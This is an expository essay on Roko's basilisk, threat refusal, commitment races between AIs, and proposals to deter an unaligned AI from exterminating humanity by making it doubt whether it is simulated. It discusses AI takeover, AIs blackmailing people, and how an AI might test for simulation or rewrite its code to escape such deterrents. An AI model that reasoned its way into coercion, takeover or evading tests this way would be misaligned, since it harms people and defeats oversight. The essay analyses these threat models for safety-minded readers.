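Roko's readers included donors to the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to see a friendly AI built before a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed that such an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Roko was worried about this kind of AI. His argument has six steps:

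1. People will eventually build a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes.
2. The AI will wish it had existed sooner, because about 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved many of them.
3. Donors could have brought it about sooner by giving more.
4. Some donors can foresee how the AI will treat them, so they will give more if its policy is to punish those who understood the risk of human extinction and held back.
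5. The AI reasons acausally, so it will carry out this policy even though the donations are by then in the past.
6. Donors who understood and held back should therefore expect punishment.

To see how a threat could work backwards in time, suppose Alice lives now, Bob will exist later, and Alice can read Bob's source code. If Bob follows CDT, Alice can see that he won't waste anything on punishing her for a choice she has already made. If he instead follows timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, he treats his decision as determining what Alice finds when she reads his code. If the code shows that he will hurt her unless she leaves him money, and she believes it, she may leave the money even though Bob doesn't exist yet.

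Roko concluded that nobody should build this kind of AI, and he wanted the institute to choose a design that couldn't use punishment as an incentive. Retellings often present the basilisk as an appeal for money instead. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the sceptical website RationalWiki that was for years the main public account, likens it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should worship God in case he exists. Roko suggested that donors who were already worried buy a lottery ticket and resolve to give away any winnings. He believed that every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so some version of the donor would win and give the money away.

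### What happened to the post

Yudkowsky replied within a day, partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and told him not to think about superintelligences that might blackmail him in enough detail to give them a motive to do it. Within hours he deleted the post and the discussion under it. He wrote in a notice that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". LessWrong then banned the subject until October 2015.

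The ban spread the idea far more widely than the post had. Most of the LessWrong users who commented on the post rejected its argument, but the ban created the legend that the site's users believed it and panicked. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The surviving evidence of fear is more limited. Roko reported that one person at the institute had had terrible nightmares about the idea. He later wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas behind it, and he put the chance of harm at something like 1 in 500. RationalWiki's editors received emails from distressed readers. Moderators had deleted the users' objections along with everything else, so anyone who was frightened had trouble finding them.

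In 2016, 1,606 current and former LessWrong users answered a survey question about whether the basilisk had ever made them anxious. According to *Roko's basilisk*, 79.4% said no, 8.8% said yes, and 11.8% said yes, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not be typical, and people can feel anxious about an argument they think is wrong. Still, about one in five reported anxiety, which is too many to dismiss the distress as an invention of journalists.

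Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right. He was shocked that Roko would publicly post an idea that Roko himself believed could get people tortured. He also worried that some unknown variant might work, and since readers had nothing to gain from any version, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He nonetheless called removing it a huge mistake.

This account largely fits what he wrote in 2010. In his angry comment, he argued that people should ignore all such blackmail, and he doubted that anyone knew enough to be a target. But he also gave two reasons for the ban, one of which was to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He thought the argument failed, but he wasn't certain that every similar argument would.

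### Why punish anyone afterwards?

Suppose the AI exists, and Ruth, who had heard of Roko's argument, kept her $1,000. Torturing her, or a copy of her, can't change what she did in 2026 and would only use up resources, so an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) won't do it.

An AI that follows FDT or UDT might. Just as a UDT agent hands over $100 after the coin lands heads, it might punish Ruth at a loss if having that policy made people more likely to give. Let *d* be the amount by which the policy raises the chance that Ruth gives, *B* the value of her gift to the AI, *k* the cost of punishing her, and *h* the chance that she holds back anyway. The policy pays only if

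*dB* > *hk*.

Ruth's fear does not make *d* positive. Like her hunch about the crystals, it doesn't depend on what the AI would do, so if fear alone makes her give, the AI gets the money without punishing anyone. Yudkowsky objected in 2014 that a blackmailing AI does best if people believe in the punishment and it uses no resources to carry it out. For *d* to be above zero, Ruth must be able to tell an AI that would punish her from one that is bluffing, which means predicting the behaviour of a program that nobody has written. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody could make themselves open to this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

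An anxious LessWrong user objected that the prediction might not have to be very good, because a tiny *d* would be enough if punishment took almost none of a superintelligence's resources. This is arithmetically correct, since if *k* is a billionth of *B* and Ruth is almost certain to hold back, any *d* above one in a billion makes the policy worthwhile.

But *d* could also be negative. When someone told Roko that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the institute's door instead of raising donations, he answered that he was on the side of the mob. The better people like Roko can foresee a punishing AI, the harder they will try to stop anyone from building it. A superintelligence might know whether such people outnumber those who would donate, but Ruth doesn't, so she can't tell whether the threat would help the AI.

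### Would it be friendly, and what would it want?

The weakest premise is that a *friendly* AI would do this. Hardly anyone wants to live in a world where an AI tortures people for giving too little to charity, so an AI that did so would not be friendly. Yudkowsky put the probability at about zero, and said that if he had expected it of some design, he would have built a different AI. Roko disagreed because he thought the AI might be a strict utilitarian. If frightening some donors brought it into existence one day earlier, it could save up to 150,000 lives. His argument assumes that the threat works, and that an AI acting on humanity's considered wishes would make a trade most people find monstrous.

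One could repair the argument by switching to an unaligned AI, which would have no scruples about torture. But if such an AI punished anyone, many of the donors Roko had in mind would be the obvious targets, because they were paying for research meant to prevent unaligned AI. In 2025 *The New York Times* quoted a blogger preoccupied with the basilisk who had come to believe that unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world.

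If more than one AI is possible, it is unclear what Ruth should do to avoid punishment. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that one could just as easily imagine an AI that makes the opposite demand. Theologians know this as the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, since a different god might punish people who believe only out of prudence. In 2020 Roko himself said that this objection defeats the basilisk. (The anthropologist Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* also draws the religious parallel, treating the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, a secular commitment that takes a religious form.) The objection doesn't require the opposing threats to cancel exactly. Ruth would need a reason to think one demand is more likely than its opposite, and Roko's argument doesn't give her one.

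Another common objection, made in RationalWiki's article, is weaker. It claims that the threat is meaningless unless you regard a simulation of yourself as you. But Ruth, like Dr Evil, can fear for herself without holding any such view, because she may be the copy. If she is the copy, however, the AI already exists and is running her, so her $1,000 can't help to build it.

Stuart Armstrong's *The AI in a box boxes you*, a LessWrong post from five months earlier, describes a threat without most of these defects. An AI on an isolated computer tells its keeper, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him, put each in the situation he was in five minutes ago, and torture each one for a thousand subjective years if it refuses. Then it asks how sure he is that he's outside the box. This AI exists and speaks to him, so he doesn't have to guess what it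 wants, and if he is a copy, it can see what he does. The threat works on a CDT agent too, for the same reason Dr Evil should surrender. Dave can still doubt that an AI could copy his mind after talking to him through a text terminal, or that a boxed computer could run millions of copies. Yudkowsky answered that he would always press the reset button at once, so any AI that could simulate him would know the threat was pointless.

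### Refusing all threats

Yudkowsky's answer is an example of a general policy. A threat costs something to carry out, so it is worth making only to someone who is likely enough to give in. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100, will carry out the threat if the victim refuses, and loses $10 by doing so. If the victim gives in with probability *v*, threatening pays only when

100*v* > 10(1 − *v*), that is, when *v* > 1/11.

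A victim who refuses more than ten times out of eleven is therefore not worth threatening, even if she occasionally gives in, provided that the blackmailer knows how often she refuses. But someone who decides case by case, and gives in whenever the punishment would be worse than giving in, will attract every blackmailer who understands how she thinks.

Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to unfair bargains. Suppose two people must agree on how to split $10 or both get nothing. You think $5 each is fair, but the other person insists on getting $6. If you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, they get slightly less than $5 on average, which is less than they would have got by asking for the fair share. You lose some deals this way, but you give people no incentive to demand more than you think is fair.

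Refusing is difficult when the threat has already been made and the punishment will be severe. Refusing still makes sense to an FDT or UDT agent, but it makes sense to a CDT agent only if she committed herself beforehand or cares about her reputation. Either way, the agent's policy is to refuse threats but accept offers, so she has to be able to tell them apart.

### When is a demand a threat?

A natural test for telling a threat from an offer is to compare what happens if you refuse with what the other agent would have done if it had never tried to influence you. It's a threat if refusing leaves you worse off, and an offer if refusing leaves you just where you would have been. A mugger who will stab you unless you hand over your wallet is threatening you, because he would have walked past if he weren't trying to get it. A baker who won't give you bread unless you pay is making an offer.

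With a powerful AI, the comparison can be hard to make. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined an AI that is torturing a billion beings and offers to stop in return for something. If it began the torture to get what it's asking for, this is blackmail and you should refuse. If it enjoys torture and would have continued anyway, its offer is a real concession and you may want to accept. The suffering and the offer are the same in both cases, but the right response depends on the AI's motive, which you can't observe.

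The same difficulty arises with rewards. A friendly AI might give an afterlife to everyone except those who declined to help build it. This is a threat to exclude Ruth if the AI would otherwise have resurrected everybody, but an offer to include her if it would otherwise have resurrected nobody. Ruth can't use a policy of refusing threats to decide what to do until she knows which is true.

### Racing to commit first

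Refusal deters only a blackmailer who learns of it, or predicts it, before committing to the threat. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, since they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and give in to any credible threat. His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver sees her do it and can still steer. Both drivers therefore want to do it first, but if they do it at the same moment, they crash.

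A blackmailer can try to overcome someone's resolve to refuse threats by committing to punish every refusal without first checking who is likely to refuse. The victim's resolve then no longer deters it. The blackmailer doesn't have to exist before the victim decides. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, the winner of a commitment race depends on the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments, not the order in which events happen. In principle, an AI of the distant future could win the race against Ruth if she worked out what it would commit to before she made up her own mind.

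Kokotajlo also worries about agents who commit to punishing bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. He mentions two standard definitions of a fair bargain, which can conflict. For example, two AIs must divide 100 units of energy, and the first can't use more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is 50 for the first and 100 for the second, so they get about 33 and 67. If the first AI uses Nash and the second uses Kalai–Smorodinsky, they demand about 117 units in total, and each considers the other a bully. If both have made unbreakable commitments to fight bullies, they fight, even though either division would have been better for both than war.

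Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a serious problem, but he gives reasons it could be worse for AIs than for people. An AI might be able to make a permanent commitment by rewriting its own code, which humans usually have no equivalent way to do. For example, when a friend of his was a toddler, she used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't bind herself to do it.

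Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that a better decision theory wouldn't guarantee that AIs avoid these races. He is writing about bargaining between AIs, not about Roko's case. The policy he examines is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are, as Yudkowsky does with the $10. This policy reliably prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other agent chooses its policy in response to yours. But the other agent may refuse to adjust its policy to yours for the same reason you refuse to adjust yours, which is to avoid being exploited. Two agents with the same decision theory may also reason differently, since they may have different evidence and expectations about whom they will meet.

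Being updateless doesn't help either. If two updateless agents both ignore each other's demands to avoid weakening their own position, they are playing a game of Chicken in which neither can see the other. Suppose winning is worth 10, swerving is worth 0 and crashing is worth -90. Driving straight on is then better than swerving if the chance that the other agent will swerve is above 90%. If each agent starts out 95% sure that the other will swerve, both drive on and crash. DiGiovanni expects capable AIs to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he doesn't think decision theory alone gives us grounds for confidence.

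### Does this revive the basilisk?

These are serious problems for AIs that can read each other's code, but they don't give Ruth a reason to give in. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away her steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver can't see it. Ruth can imagine an AI that has committed itself to punishing her, one that has committed itself to leaving her alone, and one that will punish her for helping the first, but she can't see what any of them has done. An AI could ignore her refusal and commit itself first, but the commitment wouldn't change her behaviour because she can't detect it.

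DiGiovanni's argument even counts in Ruth's favour. If two AIs of similar ability can't assume that their choices determine each other's, a superintelligence has little reason to think that its treatment of donors will determine what she does in 2026.

None of this proves that Ruth is safe. An AI might punish people out of cruelty, or because it overestimated how well they could predict it. Refusing doesn't rule that out, but neither does paying, since she doesn't know which AI to pay or whether another would punish her for it. Someone may still argue that the punishment is so terrible that any chance of it outweighs $1,000. This argument is a version of Pascal's mugging, the problem of tiny chances of enormous outcomes, and it would apply even if nobody had thought of threatening her.

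Ruth has more to fear from living people. If she would pay whenever someone described a frightening enough AI, anyone who claimed to know what the AI wanted could demand money from her. A living blackmailer can see whether she pays, and will demand more if she does.

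## Could an unaligned AI spare humanity because it might be simulated?

Three years before Roko imagined an AI that frightens people into obeying it, Rolf Nelson asked whether people could do the same to an AI. In his scenario, an unaligned AI has taken power, or is about to, and nobody on Earth can stop it. But the AI may suspect that its Earth is a simulation, and that whoever is running the simulation wants it to leave people alone.

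### Nelson's deterrent

Nelson explained the idea in a group of blog posts that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). You might persuade a rogue AI that it may be in a simulation controlled by a powerful friend of yours, who will reward it if it treats you well and punish it if it doesn't. Nelson admitted that no human would accept this reasoning, and when he came across Elga's paper on Dr Evil, he guessed that Elga himself wouldn't really surrender. But he was interested in whether an AI might accept the reasoning.

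In his main example, Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed and the other would build an unaligned AI by mistake, but nobody knows which. If people toss a coin to choose between them, they have a 50% chance of a good outcome. To improve on this, both builders promise before the toss that any friendly AI they build will recreate the unaligned AI the other would have built, and give it exactly the observations it would have had if the toss had gone the other way. The friendly AI will let the unaligned AI keep running if it leaves people alone, and switch it off otherwise.

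The unaligned AI therefore exists whoever wins the toss, and it can't tell who won. Suppose that taking over the world without regard for people is worth 1 to it, taking over but leaving people reasonably free is worth 0.999, and being switched off is worth 0. If it assigns probability *p* to being in the simulation, ruthlessness is worth 1 − *p* on average. Restraint is worth 0.999 either way, so the AI should show restraint if *p* is above 0.001. The chance of a tolerable outcome then rises from 50% to nearly 100%.

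The scheme depends on details of the AI's design. Nelson's AI assigns zero value to any future it can't compute. If the friendly AI went on to build a successor too complex for Nelson's AI to predict, Nelson's AI would act as if it were not in the simulation. If its designers had scored its rewards from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, it would seek unpredictable futures, because zero would then be the best possible score.

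Nelson listed six ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before considering that it could be in a simulation. It might reject the possibility because of a flaw in its reasoning, because its makers had built in the assumption that their world is real, or because it evolved and that assumption helped its ancestors. If it reasons as EDT recommends, it might create many simulated copies of itself. Or its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or rule out giving in to manipulation even when doing so would serve its other goals. In the first four cases the AI would be making a mistake by its own standards, since AIs in its position would do better on average if they took the possibility seriously. Nelson thought people would need luck for the plan to work, but that it might be worth trying because so much was at stake.

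A critic on LessWrong pointed out that an AI might deliberately do what Nelson feared could happen by accident. Before looking at the world, it could rewrite itself so that it can't understand threats of this kind. The simulators would see this and have no reason to threaten it, but they could resolve to punish it anyway. If they do, and the AI has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it uses up the Earth and an 89% chance if it spares it, then rewriting itself is the better choice only if it is more than 98.9% sure that it is unsimulated. This is a commitment race like those in the previous section. However, an AI has much less reason to make itself unable to understand offers, which later versions of the idea rely on.

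In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea under the name "anthropic capture". ("Anthropic" reasoning is reasoning about which observer one is.) Only the AI's uncertainty about whether it is simulated restrains it.

### Ten planets for one

The fullest version is in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Matolcsi's simulators are a human civilisation that has built a friendly AI and spread through space, and they would proceed as follows:

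1. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. In some of these, an unaligned AI takes over.
2. The simulations are good enough to convince an AI that can seize the world but hasn't yet built far more intelligent successors. If software isn't convincing enough, the simulators can use physical planets under a false sky and watch them with tiny robots.
3. The approved conduct is to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, and otherwise to leave people alone. The AI must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
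4. If the AI does this, the simulators check that the commitment will hold, reveal themselves, and give the AI ten planets in their own universe. It can use these as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone.
5. If the AI harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has made the commitment, the simulators stop it. The most it can then expect is a computer to run on.

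The commitment has to come before the tests because an AI that knew it was unsimulated would have nothing to gain by sparing anyone. Matolcsi's examples of tests include building successors clever enough to see through the deception and colonising so much of space that the simulators would have to simulate a far larger world. Once the AI has bound itself, it can run all of these tests. As it spreads, it will probably become more confident that nobody would bother to simulate so much, but it can no longer turn on the people it left behind. It would then regret its commitment, just as an AI in Dai's example regrets paying $100 after seeing heads.

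Matolcsi also published a rough list of the rewards, in planets, that he would give the AI. He would deduct planets in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over. He would still give it two planets if it permanently left some people alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran conscious copies of them in software. He would give up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind.

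Nate Soares argued in 2022 that people who strike such a bargain must first specify exactly what they want from the AI. He didn't think this was impossible, but it is one of the unsolved problems of AI safety, and he guessed that anyone who could solve it could build a friendly AI instead. Matolcsi answers that he mainly asks the AI to leave people alone, which is a much simpler request. AIs already learn in training to predict what humans will reward, and guessing what the simulators would reward is a harder problem of the same kind.

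He first hoped to get more from an AI whose only goal was to survive or to finish some limited task. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a friendly successor, but would toss a coin to decide whether it survived if it merely spared people. He later accepted that this would probably fail, because other simulators could make competing demands of the same AI. In February 2026, people on the forum were still asking whether AIs that seek reward would respond to such distant incentives.

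### How much would the survivors have to pay?

Under the threshold rule, an AI offered ten planets in exchange for one should comply if its credence that it is in this kind of simulation is above 1/11. Suppose 10% of civilisations like ours succeed, and each of these simulates 90 takeovers. Then for every 100 civilisations, there are 900 simulated takeovers and 90 real ones. An AI that has just taken over should be about 91% sure that it is in a simulation, so it should comply.

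But the number of simulations turns out not to matter. Each successful civilisation in this example gives away 900 planets. If it ran only one simulation and paid 900 planets for it, the AI's credence would fall to 10%, but the threshold would fall to 1/901, and it would pass by the same margin. Let *s* be the share of civilisations that succeed and *K* the total number of planets each of them pays out. An AI that simply wants as many planets as possible should comply if the planets it gains in the successful worlds outnumber those it loses in the others, so if

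*sK* > 1 − *s*.

Soares made this objection in the discussion of Matolcsi's post. He said that neither the simulations nor their number made a difference, and that nobody was tricking the AI, since surviving civilisations would be giving it planets in return for sparing humanity. Matolcsi agreed that an ideal maximiser would value a million rewards of ten planets no more than one reward of ten million planets. He still preferred running a million simulations, because the first AI to take over may not be an ideal reasoner and might be swayed by thinking it is probably in a simulation.

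The formula also shows why the proposal avoids one of Soares's earlier objections. In 2022, he considered people who ask an AI for half the universe and promise to reward its simulated copies with 1%, taken from the half it gives them. The AI can have everything if it refuses and 51% if it agrees, so it refuses. In Matolcsi's proposal, humans ask for one planet and offer planets that the AI never controlled in return.

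By sparing humanity, however, the AI may give up more than one planet. The fastest way to launch probes into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, so sparing people could delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. A reward of ten planets would be far too small to make up for that. But three galaxies are only about one part in five billion of what is reachable. Even if aliens are also claiming territory, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million, and he would increase the reward to cover it.

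The table applies the formula to both costs. It assumes that all the civilisations have equally large universes to draw on.

| Share of civilisations that succeed | Minimum payment if sparing people costs one planet | Minimum payment if it costs a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 1 part in 100 million of the reachable universe |
| 1% | 99 planets | about 1 part in a million |
| 1 in a million | about a million planets | about 1% |
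| 1 in a billion | about a billion planets | ten times everything the civilisation has |

If success is reasonably common, the survivors would have to give up very little, even in the right-hand column. If success is a one-in-a-billion event, they could still offer enough to persuade the AI to leave humanity a planet, but not to wait a year. Waiting might also endanger the AI's victory, since a rival could appear. Matolcsi accepts that his offer wouldn't restrain an AI in the middle of a takeover. If bombing a country makes the AI more likely to win, the gain outweighs any planets the simulators would deduct, so billions of people could die before the bargain protected anyone.

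### Are there enough survivors?

Soares thinks success may be far rarer than one in a billion. He frames this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, and each branch has a weight that works like a probability. Someone can be 20% confident that humanity will succeed without thinking that 20% of branches succeed. The 20% may only reflect uncertainty about whether the problem is easy, so that nearly every branch solves it, or hard, so that nearly every branch fails. If we do fail, the problem was probably hard, and successful branches are therefore probably rare.

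Soares gave the example of a civilisation that is 75 even-odds coincidences away from success. Its successful branches would have a weight of 1 in 2<sup>75</sup>, or about 3 in 10<sup>23</sup>. By the formula, each would have to give up about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> planets to save one. He estimated that the survivors would struggle to obtain a single star for the others even if they gave up everything they had.

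Matolcsi replied that a civilisation that diverged from ours as long as 200 years ago could run the same simulations, and so could any other civilisation that was unsure of its prospects before it succeeded. The simulators could also make the people in their simulations less competent than usual. An AI that judged its own makers hopeless would then have to consider that better-organised people might be simulating them.

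He also thought that the figure was hard to reconcile with Soares's career in AI safety. Which child a couple conceives can depend on small quantum events. If the risk of a takeover would be one in ten billion higher had Soares never been born, then such events can change the risk by about that much, which is vastly more than 3 in 10<sup>23</sup>. If no such event could make a difference, neither could anyone's work, and Soares would do more good by buying mosquito nets.

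Soares answered that he works for the sake of the worlds where the outcome isn't already settled. He had meant the extreme figure for people who are about to die as the factories approach. He thought 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they started 50 years earlier, because different people would be born. He guessed that they wouldn't be enough starting from today, but said he hadn't thought about it in detail. The dispute is therefore partly about who counts as us. Branches that split from ours last year contain people who remember us and would want to help, but if we are doomed, nearly all of those branches are too. Branches that split off a century ago contain more survivors, but those survivors have many more lost worlds to save and less reason to choose ours.

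One commenter proposed insurance as a way around this. Imagine three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing to an unaligned AI. Before anyone knows who will lose, all three agree that any survivor will compensate the AIs on the other planets for sparing the inhabitants. Each planet's people then die only if all three planets lose, so their risk falls from 1/2 to 1/8. Soares compared our position to that of a lifelong smoker with a tumour the size of a grapefruit who asks to join a cancer insurance pool, and argued that competent civilisations would think a little longer, notice that they aren't smokers, and find better partners. The commenter replied that the smoker should have joined at the age of ten, and that civilisations which don't yet know how competent they are can still join.

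Insurance also depends on failures being independent. If every civilisation fails for the same reason, none is left to rescue the others. In 2025 a LessWrong user asked whether civilisations that could rescue one another should therefore make some of their important decisions at random. This would make them less likely to fail together, though some would have to choose options they thought worse.

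### Would they spend it on this?

Survivors might have other uses for their planets. Soares guessed that one large universe would be more than twice as enjoyable as two small ones, in which case trading resources to a losing branch would be a waste. Matolcsi, who intends to contribute resources himself, answered that a whole civilisation doesn't need to agree to the trade. If the reachable universe were divided equally among the eight billion people now alive, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million, enough to make up for a year's delay if half of civilisations succeed.

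It is less clear whether Matolcsi would keep his word. Once he is safe, he has nothing left to gain by paying, and any planets he hands over are gone for good, so he is in the same position as Dai's AI after heads. One critic compared his promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he is rich. Matolcsi thought a rich adult probably would honour such a vow if it cost him one part in 100 million of his fortune. He weakened his promise after others warned that binding oneself to unfamiliar trades could invite blackmail, and now says he will pay if no serious new objection has turned up by then. An unaligned AI can allow for the chance that it won't be paid. If it thinks only half of successful civilisations will pay, the minimum payment roughly doubles.

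The survivors also have to work out which AIs to reward. Unaligned AIs might want paperclips, gold obelisks or countless other things, and Soares doubted that the survivors could tell which kind had killed their counterparts. Matolcsi replies that they can choose at random. Suppose there are a thousand equally common kinds of unaligned AI, and each surviving civilisation picks one kind at random and gives it what it wants. Each kind then receives a thousandth of the total reward, but it also gives up only a thousandth of the total resources used to spare people, so the bargain is as good for each kind as it would be if there were only one.

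Other bidders are harder to dismiss. An unaligned AI that has won could simulate its younger self and reward it for ignoring people, which resembles the fifth failure on Nelson's list. Matolcsi thinks such an AI would be outbid, because it values Earth as one planet among many and won't give ten planets for it, whereas some humans would give ten or more. This argument is convincing for AIs that want to make as much of some product as possible, but an AI or an alien species with a special interest in Earth could outbid the humans.

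### Do the details of its world tell the AI anything?

The two men argued longest over whether the payments would reach the right AI. Suppose that half of all civilisations succeed and each of these simulates two takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should be two-thirds confident that it is in a simulation. The AI then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and the name of its company's chief executive. Matolcsi argued that these facts shouldn't change its confidence because, although they are surprising, they are no more surprising in a simulation than outside one.

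Soares disagreed because the simulators have to guess what real histories look like. He compared this to gas that was once squeezed into a corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to find an arrangement of particles that looks like the gas today, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if run backwards. Similarly, physics may give appreciable weight to almost none of the histories that look plausible to a simulator. If the simulators' guesses are 10 bits less precise than physics, only about one simulation in a thousand matches a history with appreciable weight. At 50 bits it is one in 10<sup>15</sup>, and Soares thought that even a superintelligence might be out by 1,000 bits. An AI in a real history could then be almost certain that nobody was simulating it in particular.

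Matolcsi responded with a simpler case. There are only two AIs, one real and one in a simulation run by aliens. The real one wants paperclips, the simulated one wants corkscrews, and their worlds differ in many ways. Each knows that one of them is simulated but can't tell which. If the simulated AI gives up a planet, it gets ten in return, while the real one would get nothing. He expected both to give up a planet, although the aliens had never simulated anything like the real AI.

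The two positions differ over what the AI can work out. Suppose a thousand histories look plausible, physics produces only ten of them, and the simulators, who can't tell which ten, simulate all thousand equally often. An AI that also can't tell should assume it might be in any of the simulations. An AI that knows its own history is one of the ten can rule out the 99% of simulations that depict impossible histories, so its odds of being in a simulation fall by a factor of 100. A young AI is unlikely to understand the physics of whole histories better than an interstellar civilisation does. A mature one might, which is another reason for the simulators to insist on an early commitment.

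Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on the verdict of a panel of judges. While they were agreeing on terms, Soares conceded the main point. He accepted that even if the simulators guess badly, unaligned AIs should take the offer as long as they can't tell whether they are being simulated, because on balance they end up with more. He called the part of his argument about concentrating on real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect". Another commenter thought he had conceded too much, since a perfect reasoner could still distinguish real histories from simulated ones. Soares agreed that a superintelligence might be hard to fool in practice, and that simulators could get much less from it if they couldn't fool it.

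He still saw no reason for the simulators to hide. They could find an AI that had destroyed some alien species, openly offer it a star for a stored copy of its creators, and then give the creators a star of their own. An AI that expected such buyers would keep copies of us to sell. But this is much less comforting than Matolcsi's plan, because the AI could kill everyone first, and the buyers might want us for their own purposes. Matolcsi replied that hidden simulations would still protect people if the AI eventually found it had no friendly neighbours.

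### The cost to those inside

Every simulated takeover needs a simulated Earth, and in many of these simulations the AI will start killing people before anyone stops it. Matolcsi proposes that everyone the simulators create should end up glad to have existed. Ideally, the simulated humans would have no inner life, or actors from outside the simulation would play them. Otherwise, he would have the simulators give them an afterlife, which raises the same doubts as the afterlives discussed earlier.

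Neither solution works for the AI. An actor can't play it, because the simulators need to see what it would do. They can't make sure it has no feelings either, because if they only simulated unfeeling AIs, a real AI with feelings would know it was unsimulated and could do what it liked. They therefore have to create AIs that may be conscious and deceive them, and Matolcsi thinks they owe something even to those that refuse to cooperate. Under his rule, an AI that was bound to be miserable, whatever anyone gave it, could infer that decent simulators would never have made it. It would then conclude that it was unsimulated and had no reason to spare anyone. Matolcsi would rather accept this danger than break the rule.

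An ideal maximiser responds to the total reward, so simulators who expected to deal with one could run a single simulation with a very large reward, or run none if they could predict the AI's conduct in some other way. Running a million simulations is useful only for persuading an AI that is swayed by how many there are. Matolcsi's wish to persuade as many kinds of AI as possible therefore conflicts with the aim of creating as few victims as possible.

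### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody can yet check: how many civilisations succeed, how much is lost by a year's delay, whether a young AI could recognise a simulation, and whether it would listen to such arguments at all. An AI might refuse to swap the planet in front of it for ten that it has never seen. Matolcsi doubts that an AI with this attitude could take over the world, but he notes that plenty of shrewd politicians would never take an argument about simulations seriously.

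Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. If the value of a civilisation grows in proportion to its resources, giving away ten planets to save one loses more value than it saves. Matolcsi is sympathetic to this view, but he would still make the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He complains that some people warn parents that AI will kill their children, yet wouldn't give up a billionth of humanity's future resources to prevent it. People also disagree about whether a rescued copy is as good as a spared original. Someone who thinks it is could let the AI kill people, recreate them afterwards, and keep the resources they would have given the AI to spare them.

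They differ most over how to describe success. Matolcsi thinks his argument is a strong case against being more than 80% sure that an unaligned AI would kill literally everyone. One critic objected that telling people the AI might leave them alone would badly mislead them. Even if the bargain held, humanity would lose control of its future and nearly all of the universe it might have reached, which the critic considers far worse than the deaths of a few billion people. The bargain is also no reason to worry less about building a friendly AI, because only civilisations that have built one can provide the planets the bargain depends on.

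## Should a tiny chance of an enormous outcome decide what you do?

Matolcsi's simulators offer an AI ten planets for sparing one, and they can't offer more planets than they have. But anyone who claims to speak for a simulator can promise as much as they like. Under the threshold rule, a larger reward makes complying worthwhile at a lower credence. If the promise is large enough, what Ruth does with her $1,000 could depend on a simulator she considers almost impossible.

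### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill a vast number of people. For this to be true, our world would have to be a simulation, and the stranger would have to be in touch with whoever runs it. That is extremely unlikely, but he can name so many victims that the number is still enormous when multiplied by the tiny probability.

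Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers a magical reward in return. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal would give up one happy day for an average of 100. He values every happy day equally, so he hands over the wallet.

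Suppose a stranger tells Ruth that he speaks for the simulator running her world. If she gives him her $1,000, which would otherwise buy her about ten happy days, the simulator will give her 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If she is as sceptical as Pascal and puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, the expected reward is 100 days, ten times what she gives up. A policy of refusing threats, which helped against Roko's basilisk, doesn't help here because nobody is threatening her.

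Ruth might answer that the more he promises, the less she believes him. That protects her only if her credence falls as fast as the promise grows. If he promises 1,000 times as much and her credence falls only tenfold, the expected reward grows 100-fold.

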